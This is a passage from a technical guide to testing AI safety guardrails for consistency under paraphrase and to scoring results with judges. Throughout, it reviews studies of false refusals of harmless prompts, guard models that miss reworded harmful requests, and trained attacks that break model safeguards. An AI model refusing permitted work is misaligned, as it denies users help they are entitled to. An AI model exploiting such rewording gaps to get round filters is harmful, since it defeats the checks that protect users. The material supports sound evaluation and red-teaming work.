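| Prepositions | 84.9% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms | 84.3% | 71.0% |
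| Active or passive voice | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Formal style | 91.9% | 88.7% |
| African American English | 63.6% | 80.3% |

A paraphrase can fail even if it keeps the original meaning. About 45% of the synonym paraphrases that annotators rejected had changed the meaning. GPT-4o's rejected preposition changes all kept the meaning, and most of them just sounded unnatural.

No single similarity threshold separated valid from invalid paraphrases for all five kinds of change. The perplexity filter also marked many valid sentences in African American English as unrealistic, so Chataigner and colleagues dropped it for that dialect. A tester who kept the filter would unknowingly exclude speakers of that dialect from the test.

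When no paraphrase of a passage survived the filters, AUGMENT put the original passage back. That was reasonable for measuring how bias scores change, which was its purpose. In a refusal test, this substitution would add identical copies of the original and make the guardrail look more consistent than it is, so the tester should leave the gap unfilled and report it.

### When the rewording changes the request

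A parent whose child has just drunk from the medicine bottle may ask, "How much fever syrup is dangerous for a four-year-old?" The assistant should send that parent to emergency help. The question shares nearly all its words with the original dosage question, but treating the two differently isn't inconsistent, because the parent may be facing an emergency.

Such slips can dominate a result. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied whether models give up an answer when the user objects to it. The researchers wrote five versions of each kind of objection. Models appeared to abandon their answer 0.9% of the time with the version from the researchers' earlier work, but 25% to 30% of the time with three of the others, which left out an explicit request to reconsider. In many of these cases the model hadn't abandoned its answer. It had read that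 its friends disagreed and replied that it had no friends. A second round of grading found that between 50% and 99% of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, were of this kind.

The researchers chose their prompt wordings before the experiment and kept them afterwards, because replacing prompts after seeing the results would let them tune the outcome. They corrected the grading instead. Guardrail testers can likewise keep a faulty paraphrase in the records, mark it, and report the results with and without it.

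### Four measures for one cluster

Suppose the tester sends ten wordings of the dosage question and the assistant refuses eight.

| Measure | Meaning | Result for 8 refusals in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean refusal | Share of wordings the system refuses | 80% |
| Worst case | Whether any wording gets the wrong decision | Failure |
| Unanimity | Whether all wordings get the same decision | No |
| Flip rate | Share of pairs of wordings that get opposite decisions | 35.6% |

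For the flip rate, the tester compares every wording with every other. In a cluster of $n$ wordings with $k$ refusals, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and $k(n-k)$ of them combine a refusal with an answer:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here, $8 \times 2 = 16$ of the 45 pairs disagree, or 35.6%. The maximum for ten wordings is 55.6%, which occurs when the model refuses five and answers five.

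Within one cluster, the mean refusal determines the flip rate. The flip rate becomes informative when the tester averages it over many clusters. The two systems below each refuse 80 of 100 prompts, made up of ten wordings of each of ten requests.

| | Refuses 8 wordings of every request | Refuses 8 requests in every wording and 2 in none |
|---|---|---|
| Mean refusal | 80% | 80% |
| Requests answered in at least one wording | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
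| Unanimous clusters | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average flip rate | 35.6% | 0% |

A user can get any of the ten answers from the first system by rewording the question a few times. Rewording doesn't change what the second system refuses, but that system answers anyone who asks about two of the topics. The first system needs training on varied wordings. Adding a rule for the two missing topics may be enough to fix the second.

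The flip rate is also symmetrical: two refusals in ten give the same 35.6% as eight, so the mean refusal rate should be reported with it. Larger clusters tend to make the worst-case result worse, because each added wording is another chance for the model to fail. The expected flip rate doesn't depend on cluster size, which makes it easier to compare between studies.

One bad paraphrase can distort the flip rate. If nine wordings are equivalent and the tenth asks for something the assistant should answer, an assistant that correctly refuses the nine and answers the tenth gives different decisions on 9 of 45 pairs, for a flip rate of 20%. A low flip rate means that the wordings are strongly correlated trials, so they give less evidence than their number suggests. Larsen also saw decisions change on identical prompts, so some flips are not caused by wording. Sending each wording several times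 lets the tester separate these flips from those caused by wording.

### ParaGuard

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, applied this approach to false refusals. Their dataset, ParaGuard, starts from 2,000 seeds out of three public collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A generator wrote five variants of each seed by changing words, tone or the strength of keywords, or by rewriting the whole request. Each variant had to pass three automatic gates:

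- **Same intent:** a cosine similarity to the seed of at least 0.60.
- **Different wording:** a Jaccard overlap of characters of at most 0.90. This is the number of shared elements divided by the number that occur in either text.
- **Harmlessness:** a combined risk score between 0.30 and 0.70 from three classifiers.

Anonto and colleagues sent the finished set of 10,724 prompts to nine models at temperature zero, with each prompt placed inside a fixed safety instruction. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "cannot".

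They then looked for refusals that contradicted other decisions. For each refused prompt, the program finds the five most similar prompts that the same model accepted. It compares each pair on three token-level signals: how far apart the token embeddings are (drift), how much the probabilities of the tokens differ (shift), and how much the perplexities differ (contrast). The confusion score of a refused prompt $r$ and an accepted prompt $a$ is the weighted sum

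$$CS(a,r) = 0.4\,\text{drift} + 0.1\,\text{shift} + 0.5\,\text{contrast}$$

Each refused prompt's confusion value is the average of its five scores. The Confusion Index is the mean of these values over all refused prompts, the Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with a value of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the values.

| Model | Refused prompts | Share refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
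|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 6,670 | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6,342 | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.92% | 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | 499 | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% | 0.038 |
| Mistral Nemo | 517 | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.70% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 204 | 1.90% | 0.683 | 2.45% | 0.035 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 500 | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 674 | 6.29% | 0.754 | 41.30% | 0.031 |
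| GPT-4o-mini | 409 | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.10% | 0.033 |
| o3 | 874 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.70% | 0.030 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refuse about 4.7% of prompts, but Mistral's Confusion Rate is 40.88% (204 of 499 refusals) and Qwen's is 0.40% (2 of 500). Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen's refusals are consistent across similar prompts, while Mistral's contradict its other decisions. If so, a conventional benchmark that counts false refusals would not show the large difference between the two models.

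The scores support this conclusion only weakly. The averages, 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, are only about two standard deviations apart, but the 0.75 threshold exaggerates the contrast because it falls near the middle of Mistral's values and near the top of Qwen's. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, about 83% of Mistral's and 19% of Qwen's would exceed a threshold of 0.70. Each model's scores also depend on its own embeddings and probabilities, so 0.75 may not mean the same thing for both.

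The Confusion Rate isn't a flip rate either, because the five accepted prompts compared with each refused one can come from anywhere in the dataset and need not be paraphrases of it. All three signals measure differences, so a refused prompt with less similar neighbours can get a higher score. A model that refuses a request in every wording still gets a confusion score for it, based on other requests. This may inflate the results for the Llama 2 models, which refuse so many prompts that fewer accepted ones are left for comparison. Anonto and colleagues could have counted opposite decisions within each cluster from the same data, but they don't report this.

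The dataset's cosine similarity threshold of 0.60 is loose enough to admit questions on the same topic that ask for different things, and the paper describes no human audit. Searching for "cannot" also wrongly counts as a refusal an answer that says a customer cannot return an opened bottle. The harmlessness gate accepts only prompts in the middle of the risk scale, all meant to be harmless, so the results cover false refusals but not missed harm.

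Anonto and colleagues also find that refusals of risky-sounding prompts are more consistent than refusals of safe paraphrases, but the evidence is weak. Their percentages for Mistral 7B imply that 5 of the 18 refusals in the high-risk group are above the threshold. In one group of low-risk paraphrases, 19 of 32 are above it, but in another only 3 of 11 are, a slightly lower share than in the high-risk group.

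Most of the models tested in ParaGuard are small or old. Current models refuse few of the prompts in familiar tests for false refusal. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a set of models that includes Claude Opus 5 refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in one such test, XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject set. A repeat of ParaGuard on current models would need seed prompts about as difficult as those in FalseReject to produce enough refusals to compare.

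### Harmful requests in different words

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested for missed harm by sending many variations of harmful requests to two older OpenAI models. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of 1,625 variations and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of 1,649. Most base requests got the same decision in every variation. Changes in decision, or flips, were concentrated in certain kinds of request. The flip rates for text related to ransomware were 16% and 24%, while requests for malware code never flipped on either model. An average over all topics hides these differences, so a test report should give flip rates by topic.

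*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) controlled intent more strictly than ParaGuard. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions that differed only in how plainly they stated their aim, and both language models and human annotators checked that the intent was the same. He sampled eight responses to each version from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model, and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 1.9% of requests in one version and 52.6% in another. Graders rated most of the answers harmful when they compared them with the original request, so the rewording had not made the request milder.

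Guard models in front of Gemma tended to miss the requests that Gemma answered. Karne set each guard to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The guards caught requests that Gemma refused at 1.1 to 6.4 times the rate of requests it answered, depending on the guard and the version. Multiplying Gemma's failure rate by a guard's would therefore underestimate the risk, because it treats the two as independent. Adding more guards while keeping the total rate of false alarms the same barely helped, because the guards relied on similar cues.

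### Guard models under paraphrase

An output filter has to handle any phrasing the model produces, so in *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased answers instead of user prompts. In their opening example, two refusals differ only in phrasing, but a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

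For the main test, Pinneri and Louizos had a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset on toxic language. The same model paraphrased the answers and judged whether the paraphrases kept the meaning. They checked the model's judgments on a standard set of sentence pairs, where its precision on highly similar pairs was over 90%. They then scored the original answers and the paraphrases with six open guards from three families.

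Their label flip rate is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. It resembles the worst-case measure and grows with the number of paraphrases, so it isn't comparable with the pairwise flip rate above. They grouped the original answers by how confident the guard was about them and calculated the rate for each group.

| Guard's score for the original answer | Range of label flip rates across six guards |
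|---|---|
| Confidently safe (0.75 or more) | 0.06% to 0.80% |
| Ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) | 23.6% to 83.3% |
| Confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) | 35.7% to 75.0% |

Flips in the ambiguous range are unsurprising, since a small change in the score can move it across the 0.5 threshold. The bottom row is more worrying because it means that a guard can rate an answer unsafe with high confidence and still pass a paraphrase of it. Some of the guards' rates in that row are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that few answers fell into it, so the individual rates are imprecise.

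Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied a related question about input filters, which is whether guards that do well on published test prompts also do well on new ones. He tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. Every guard in his comparison was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

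Part of this gap comes from the mix of prompts. By the study's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones, so a guard that lets most prompts through scores much higher on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B does this, and its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. But the published figures imply that it caught about 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its ability to detect harm may not have changed. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's detection rate did fall, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

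The cause is less clear. Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training, or the new prompts may simply be harder. Young acknowledges that he can't tell which. The new prompts are also different attacks, not paraphrases of the public ones, so the study measures how well a guard handles unfamiliar requests, not how consistently it treats the same request when reworded.

In one part of the study, Young tested invariance by keeping all 1,445 prompts and changing the instructions that told five of the guards how to classify them. Across seven sets of instructions, Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. An operator who rewrites a guard's instructions should therefore test it again.

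### Consistency training

The obvious remedy is to train a model to make the same decision for every wording. Pinneri and Louizos did this for guards without any new human labels. For each set of paraphrases, they computed one target score $\hat p$ from the guard's own scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then trained the guard to reduce the average distance from it:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i-\hat p\rvert$$

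With the mean as the target, flips became rare, but the guards drifted towards labelling everything safe and lost accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers with human safety labels. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a target that depends on how the paraphrases' scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority. If a few score much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. For a symmetrical set, it is the 40th.

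With this target, the label flip rate, averaged over the three confidence ranges, fell by about 58% across the six guards, and accuracy rose by about 2.5% in relative terms. Results were mixed for styles not used in training, such as legal jargon or pirate talk. The larger Llama Guard and Granite guards flipped less often on unsafe answers but more often on safe ones, where Llama Guard's rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% and Granite's from 18.9% to 26.9%. In a deployed product, the extra flips on safe answers would be new false refusals.

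To fix this, Karne trained Qwen3Guard on labelled requests, with the harmful ones in all three versions and the harmless ones in a matching range of styles, so that style no longer predicted the label. The guard then caught 89% of the harmful requests that Gemma answers, up from 24%. Adding only harmless prompts that sound harmful, a common fix for false refusals, taught the guard to discount indirect phrasing.

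For the main language model, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compared two ways of training. In both, a frozen copy of the model serves as the teacher and sees the plain harmful request, which it refuses. The student, which starts as an identical copy, sees a disguised version of the same request. In the older method, the teacher writes its replies in advance and the student learns to imitate them. In the newer one, the student writes its own reply $y$ at every step and the teacher scores it token by token. Training reduces the difference

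$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde x) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the plain request, $\tilde x$ is the disguised one, and $\pi$ is the probability a model gives to the next token. If the student starts to comply, it produces tokens that it considers likely but that a teacher about to refuse considers very unlikely, so training lowers the student's probability of producing them. The method is "on-policy" because the student learns from its own current replies, including its mistakes, rather than from a fixed set of examples.

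Han and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the untrained models failed on 32% to 38% of the test requests. Models given on-policy training failed on at most 1%, and those trained with the older method failed on at most 4%. The researchers then trained a separate attack program against each model. These programs succeeded on an average of 97% of requests against the untrained models and on close to none against those with on-policy training.

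The paper reports conflicting results for the older method under this attack, so the size of the new method's advantage is uncertain. The abstract gives the older method a defence rate of 87%, but the introduction describes an attacker that defeats it on 87% of requests, and the results section gives an average of 5% of requests broken. The sample of 100 requests also limits the claim for the new method. By the rule of three, a model that withstands all of them could still have a failure rate of up to 3%.

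The clearer advantage of on-policy training is that models keep more of their abilities. Training gpt-oss-20b on jailbreaks with the older method reduced its accuracy to single digits on three general benchmarks, including one for mathematics, and made it refuse many more harmless requests. With on-policy training, it kept substantial ability. In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained models to mention relevant safety facts in their answers. On-policy training then lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of harmless prompts from 0.89 to 0.81, which they attribute to more false refusals on a few topics.

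The method can only spread decisions the model already makes, so if the teacher answers the plain request, the student has no refusal to learn.

### Consistent and wrong

A guard that blocks every message has a flip rate of zero, and so does one that blocks nothing. Metamorphic testing can show that at least one of two decisions is wrong when they differ, but it can't show whether matching decisions are correct.

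Training for consistency can leave such errors in place. Pinneri and Louizos's training cut the smaller ShieldGemma guard's average label flip rate from 35.0% to 6.5%, but raised its accuracy on BeaverTails only from 48.0% to 49.1%. Similarly, Qwen3Guard's accuracy was stable across seven sets of instructions, but it failed on two-thirds of Young's new prompts.

Consistency training can even make an error worse. If the pharmacy's assistant wrongly treats dosage questions about herbal medicines as permitted, the training could make it answer wordings of those questions that it used to refuse. The flip rate would fall, but the number of harmful answers would rise.

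To catch this, the tester needs a correct label for each seed and a harmless counterpart that uses similar words, as in *HateCheck*. The paraphrases don't need their own labels. For every cluster of questions about how much syrup to give, the pharmacy's test would include a cluster about whether the bottle comes with a measuring spoon. The assistant passes if it refuses every wording in the first cluster and answers every wording in the second.

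## Scoring thousands of answers without fooling oneself

A script that sends 100,000 dosage questions gets back far more answers than the pharmacy's staff can read. The tester needs a judge, a model, classifier or person that labels each answer as refused, harmless or harmful. At high volume, even rare mistakes by the judge can dominate the result.

### How judges err

The judge that takes the least compute is a keyword rule that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that". It always gives the same text the same label, but it labels unfamiliar refusals as answers and some answers as refusals. It is also sensitive to format. In a paraphrase test, the model may refuse a reworded question in a table or a list. A rule written for plain sentences may miss that refusal, which makes a change of format look like a change of decision.

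A classifier trained on labelled examples copes with more varied wording, but according to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), it can take refusal phrases as a sign of a safe answer. A reply that apologises and then states the dose might therefore pass.

Language model judges, which follow written instructions, can make the opposite mistake. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that process audio, had people check a judge's labels on 500 answers. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless related text, such as advice on prevention.

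The people who provide the reference labels also disagree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of safety judges, used hired labellers who first had to pass a ten-question quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with the labellers 95% of the time on whether an answer was harmful. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, mentions that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. This pulls people's labels towards the verdict, so testers should hide it.

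### Answers that are neither refusal nor help

Many answers fit neither "refused" nor "harmful", so the pharmacy's tester needs more labels and a rule for each, written before the test starts.

| Reply to the dose question | Label | Missed harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the customer to a pharmacist | Refusal | No |
| Talks kindly about fever and never gives a dose | Evasion | No |
| Gives a range and says to check the child's weight | Partial answer | Yes, under the pharmacy's rule |
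| States a precise but wrong dose | Wrong answer | Yes |
| Is empty or breaks off | Invalid | Unknown; report separately |

How to score a wrong answer depends on the harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted incorrect instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply. That rule suits the pharmacy, where a wrong dose may be worse than a right one. A wrong answer about weapons may be useless to an attacker, but only an expert can tell whether it is.

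Partial answers cause much of the disagreement between judges. Larsen had two language models label the same 35,005 answers. They agreed on 89.1%, and about three-quarters of their disagreements involved the partial label. When he kept only the answers on which both agreed, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that drop may come from removing real variation, because judges tend to disagree on borderline answers.

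### A small error repeated a thousand times

Suppose the assistant never gives a dose, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. If its errors are independent, the formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance of at least one false flag:

| False-positive rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
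| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

With a 0.1% rate and 1,000 attempts per request, the tester would report that 63% of requests had broken the guardrail, although none had.

In practice, the errors aren't fully independent. If the assistant always gives the same refusal to a request, a judge with no randomness gives the same verdict every time, so its errors are concentrated in a few requests and affect every attempt at them. Judges that sample their verdicts add random errors. Larsen's judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1, gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

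Rare harm also means most flags are false. If 10 of the pharmacy's 100,000 answers are harmful and the judge catches all of them, a 0.1% false-positive rate still adds about 100 false flags. Only about 9% of flagged answers are then harmful, even though the judge labelled 99.9% of answers correctly.

### How reliable safety judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows what this does to published results. The researchers ran several attacks on four open models, flagged suspicious answers with one judge, and had people label 6,642 of those flagged answers. People rated 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently by swapping two percentages.)

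The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. Their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. One judge scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on a larger Gemma model's. Moving the threshold between safe and harmful didn't solve the problem.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found much better agreement. Two people labelled 300 answers in ten languages, and a GPT-5.2 judge agreed with them on 93.2% to 96.6% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.80 and 0.83.

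The two results are compatible because the samples differ. Zhang and colleagues drew from all answers, including many plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The audit used only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, rightly or wrongly. The near-chance accuracy it found therefore applies to the answers that determine an attack success rate, rather than to answers in general. The audit's judges were also older and smaller than GPT-5.2, and none was a current flagship model.

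### Confirming the hits

The simplest remedy is to have a person read the flagged answers. In the pharmacy example, that means reading about 110 answers instead of 100,000. For ASR@N, the reader can stop at the first real hit for each request.

A second judge can help, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the audit, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When three judges had all mislabelled an answer, the fourth was right in as few as 17% of cases. Majority votes don't help much with shared errors.

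Asking the same judge again removes only its random errors. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict every time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. With the judge's temperature at zero, the extra verdicts changed nothing.

The rule of ten also discards real hits. If a judge flags a harmful answer 90% of the time, that answer gets ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. In one of the experiments, which used only ten test prompts, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the ten-verdict success rate from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction contradicts its results section by describing this 54-point drop as an inflation of single-verdict rates.

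People should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, since checking only the flagged answers can't reveal harm the judge missed. If they read 3,000 passed answers and find no harm, the rate of missed harm could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three, or about 100 answers in the pharmacy's 100,000.

### Correcting the total

When a person can't check every flag, the tester can correct the overall rate. This takes two numbers from a sample labelled by people: the sensitivity $q_1$, which is the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and the specificity $q_0$, which is the share of harmless answers it passes. If the true harmful rate is $\theta$, the judge's reported rate $p$ combines correct and false flags:

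$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for judged results:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

The *SARSteer* labels imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. If it flagged 20% of the answers in a new test, the corrected rate would be 7.4%. If it flagged 10%, the formula would return about −4%, because the judge should flag 13.7% of answers even when all are harmless. A negative result means that the error rates were estimated from too few labels or don't fit the new answers.

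Small samples make this likely. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For a judge with 54% accuracy on a balanced sample, as in the audit, the denominator is 0.08, which makes any error in the reported rate about twelve times larger.

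The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in both error rates as well as in the test itself. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for judged peer reviews by drawing thousands of new samples from its data and correcting each one. It resamples whole papers because comparisons within a paper are related. A guardrail tester would resample whole requests for the same reason.

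Correcting for a judge's errors works best for common outcomes, such as the share of harmless questions the assistant refuses, and poorly for rare failures. Just to show that a judge's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless answers with no false flags, so reading the flagged answers is usually less work.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct). In one comparison, this moved the attack with the highest reported success rate to last place. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong. But precision depends on how common harmful answers are, so reusing it for a new system is even less safe than reusing sensitivity and specificity.

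### Separating wording from chance

Running each wording in a paraphrase test several times shows how much of the flip rate comes from chance, through either the model's sampling or the judge's errors.

Suppose the assistant refuses one wording with probability $a$ and another with probability $b$. One answer to each will get opposite decisions with probability $a(1-b)+b(1-a)$. Two answers to the first wording will disagree with probability $2a(1-a)$, and two answers to the second with probability $2b(1-b)$. Subtracting the average of these two chance rates from the rate between wordings leaves

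$$(a-b)^2$$

If the assistant refuses the first wording 90% of the time and the second 70%, the decisions differ in 34% of pairs. Two runs of the same wording differ 30% of the time, averaged over the two wordings, so the change in wording adds 4 points. Without the repeated runs, the tester might attribute all 34% to the paraphrase.

A tester can measure how much the judge contributes to label changes by having it label the same stored answer more than once. Larsen found 81 prompts whose label changed between runs of Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero. For nine of them, all five answers were identical, so the judge alone caused the change. Nine is a minimum, because the judge may also have erred on answers that differed slightly.

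Zhang and colleagues compared which prompts different models refuse and looked for a common pattern. The strongest pattern explained 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. They concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm largely through one shared tendency, which random variation had obscured when they used only one answer per prompt.

### Changes caused by the server

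Rounding differences between server batches can also change a decision. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, accepted for an ICML 2026 workshop, Kadadekar (2026) measured this effect by sending the same prompts at temperature zero under different batch conditions and comparing the labels pair by pair. Kadadekar used both safety prompts and capability prompts, such as knowledge and reasoning questions, to see whether refusals changed more often than ordinary answers.

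In the first study, with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. One reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. The other 46 (73%) were scoring errors, such as refusals worded differently. This lowered the estimated rate for safety labels to about 0.16%. A fair comparison would need the same check on both sets of labels, so the initial gap is weak evidence that batching affects safety more than capability.

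The gap also disappeared in a larger study of 15 models, where safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Of the changes, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. The labels came from automatic text patterns without the manual check, so these rates may include many of the same scoring errors. The best predictor of changed refusals was how often batching changed a model's output at all.

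Kadadekar also reran 55 suspect cases from the first study on one type of server. 22 labels changed with the standard software, and none changed with a setting that makes calculations independent of the batch. This confirms the cause for those cases, but not for other servers or large models. In another test, he found no overall effect from changing the other requests in the batch, although the test could detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points. He recommends testing refusals with the deployed product's software and batch settings, and doesn't advise against batching.

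### Which layer refused

The owner can tell from the logs whether the input filter or the language model stopped a request. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted exact copies of the filter's fixed message as blocks and had a judge identify the model's own refusals among the remaining answers. A search for similar wording would have counted some of the model's refusals as blocks.

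They tested one guard model in front of two open models, with 100 prompts per combination. The guard's share of all refusals depended on what it received:

| What the guard received | Blocked by guard | Refused by model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part of the harmful request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

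The last row can't occur in a real product, where the guard never receives the plain version. Some test programs give the guard the plain version by mistake, which makes it look far better than it is.

In another comparison, one system refused 100 of 100 requests and another refused 91. The guard produced 99 of the first system's refusals and none of the second's. The pharmacy using the second system would be paying for a filter that blocked nothing in that test, and might discover this only after switching to a more permissive language model.

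These shares show which component refused, but not how much harm the guard prevented, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. To measure the harm prevented, the owner has to repeat the test with the guard switched off.

How to fix a mistaken refusal depends on which layer produced it. If the filter refuses harmless questions about measuring spoons, the owner can adjust its threshold or retrain it on them. If the model refuses them, the owner has to change its instructions or training. Testers without access to the logs have to infer the layer from the system's behaviour. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) reports doing this with an average F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, of 98%.

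### Comparing one model with another

Two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published claim that one attack was better than another because it succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%. The 89% figure counted the best of 392 answers per request, while the 31% figure counted a single answer. In their test on a small Llama 2 model, sending plain requests 50 times at a high temperature gave a success rate of 83%. The best specialised attack in another study had reached 88% with a different judge.

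The prompts may not measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, and one was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Only one of the ten prompts on political activities was clearly a request for something OpenAI's policy forbids. A model that answers the other nine gets a worse score without having done anything wrong.

Judge errors can also create a difference between equally safe systems. In an example from the paper, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates imply the following errors:

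| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers flagged | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Overall accuracy hides this bias, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack. A labelled sample of one model's answers shouldn't be used to correct another model's scores unless a check shows that the judge makes similar errors on both.

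Prompt difficulty is a further problem when models face different test sets. Zhang, Patel and colleagues address it with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They model the chance that model $j$ gives a safe response to prompt $i$ in language $L$ as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

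The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The model's general robustness is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's basic difficulty is $\beta_i$, the language's general difficulty is $\gamma_L$, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. In English, with $\alpha_i=1$ and $\theta_j=1$, a model responds safely to 88% of prompts with difficulty −1 and to 50% of prompts with difficulty 1. Its raw scores on two such test sets would look as if they came from different models.

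The researchers fitted this to 1.9 million results from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok models in ten languages. Twenty-two configurations failed most often in English, although earlier work had suggested that safety is weakest in languages with little training data. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 35.2% of the English prompts and 18.8% of the Bengali ones. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, though severe mistranslations caused some of the largest values.

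If the pharmacy's assistant gives doses more readily in Bengali across all questions, it needs better training or filtering in that language. If it does so for only one question, the tester should first check that question's translation.

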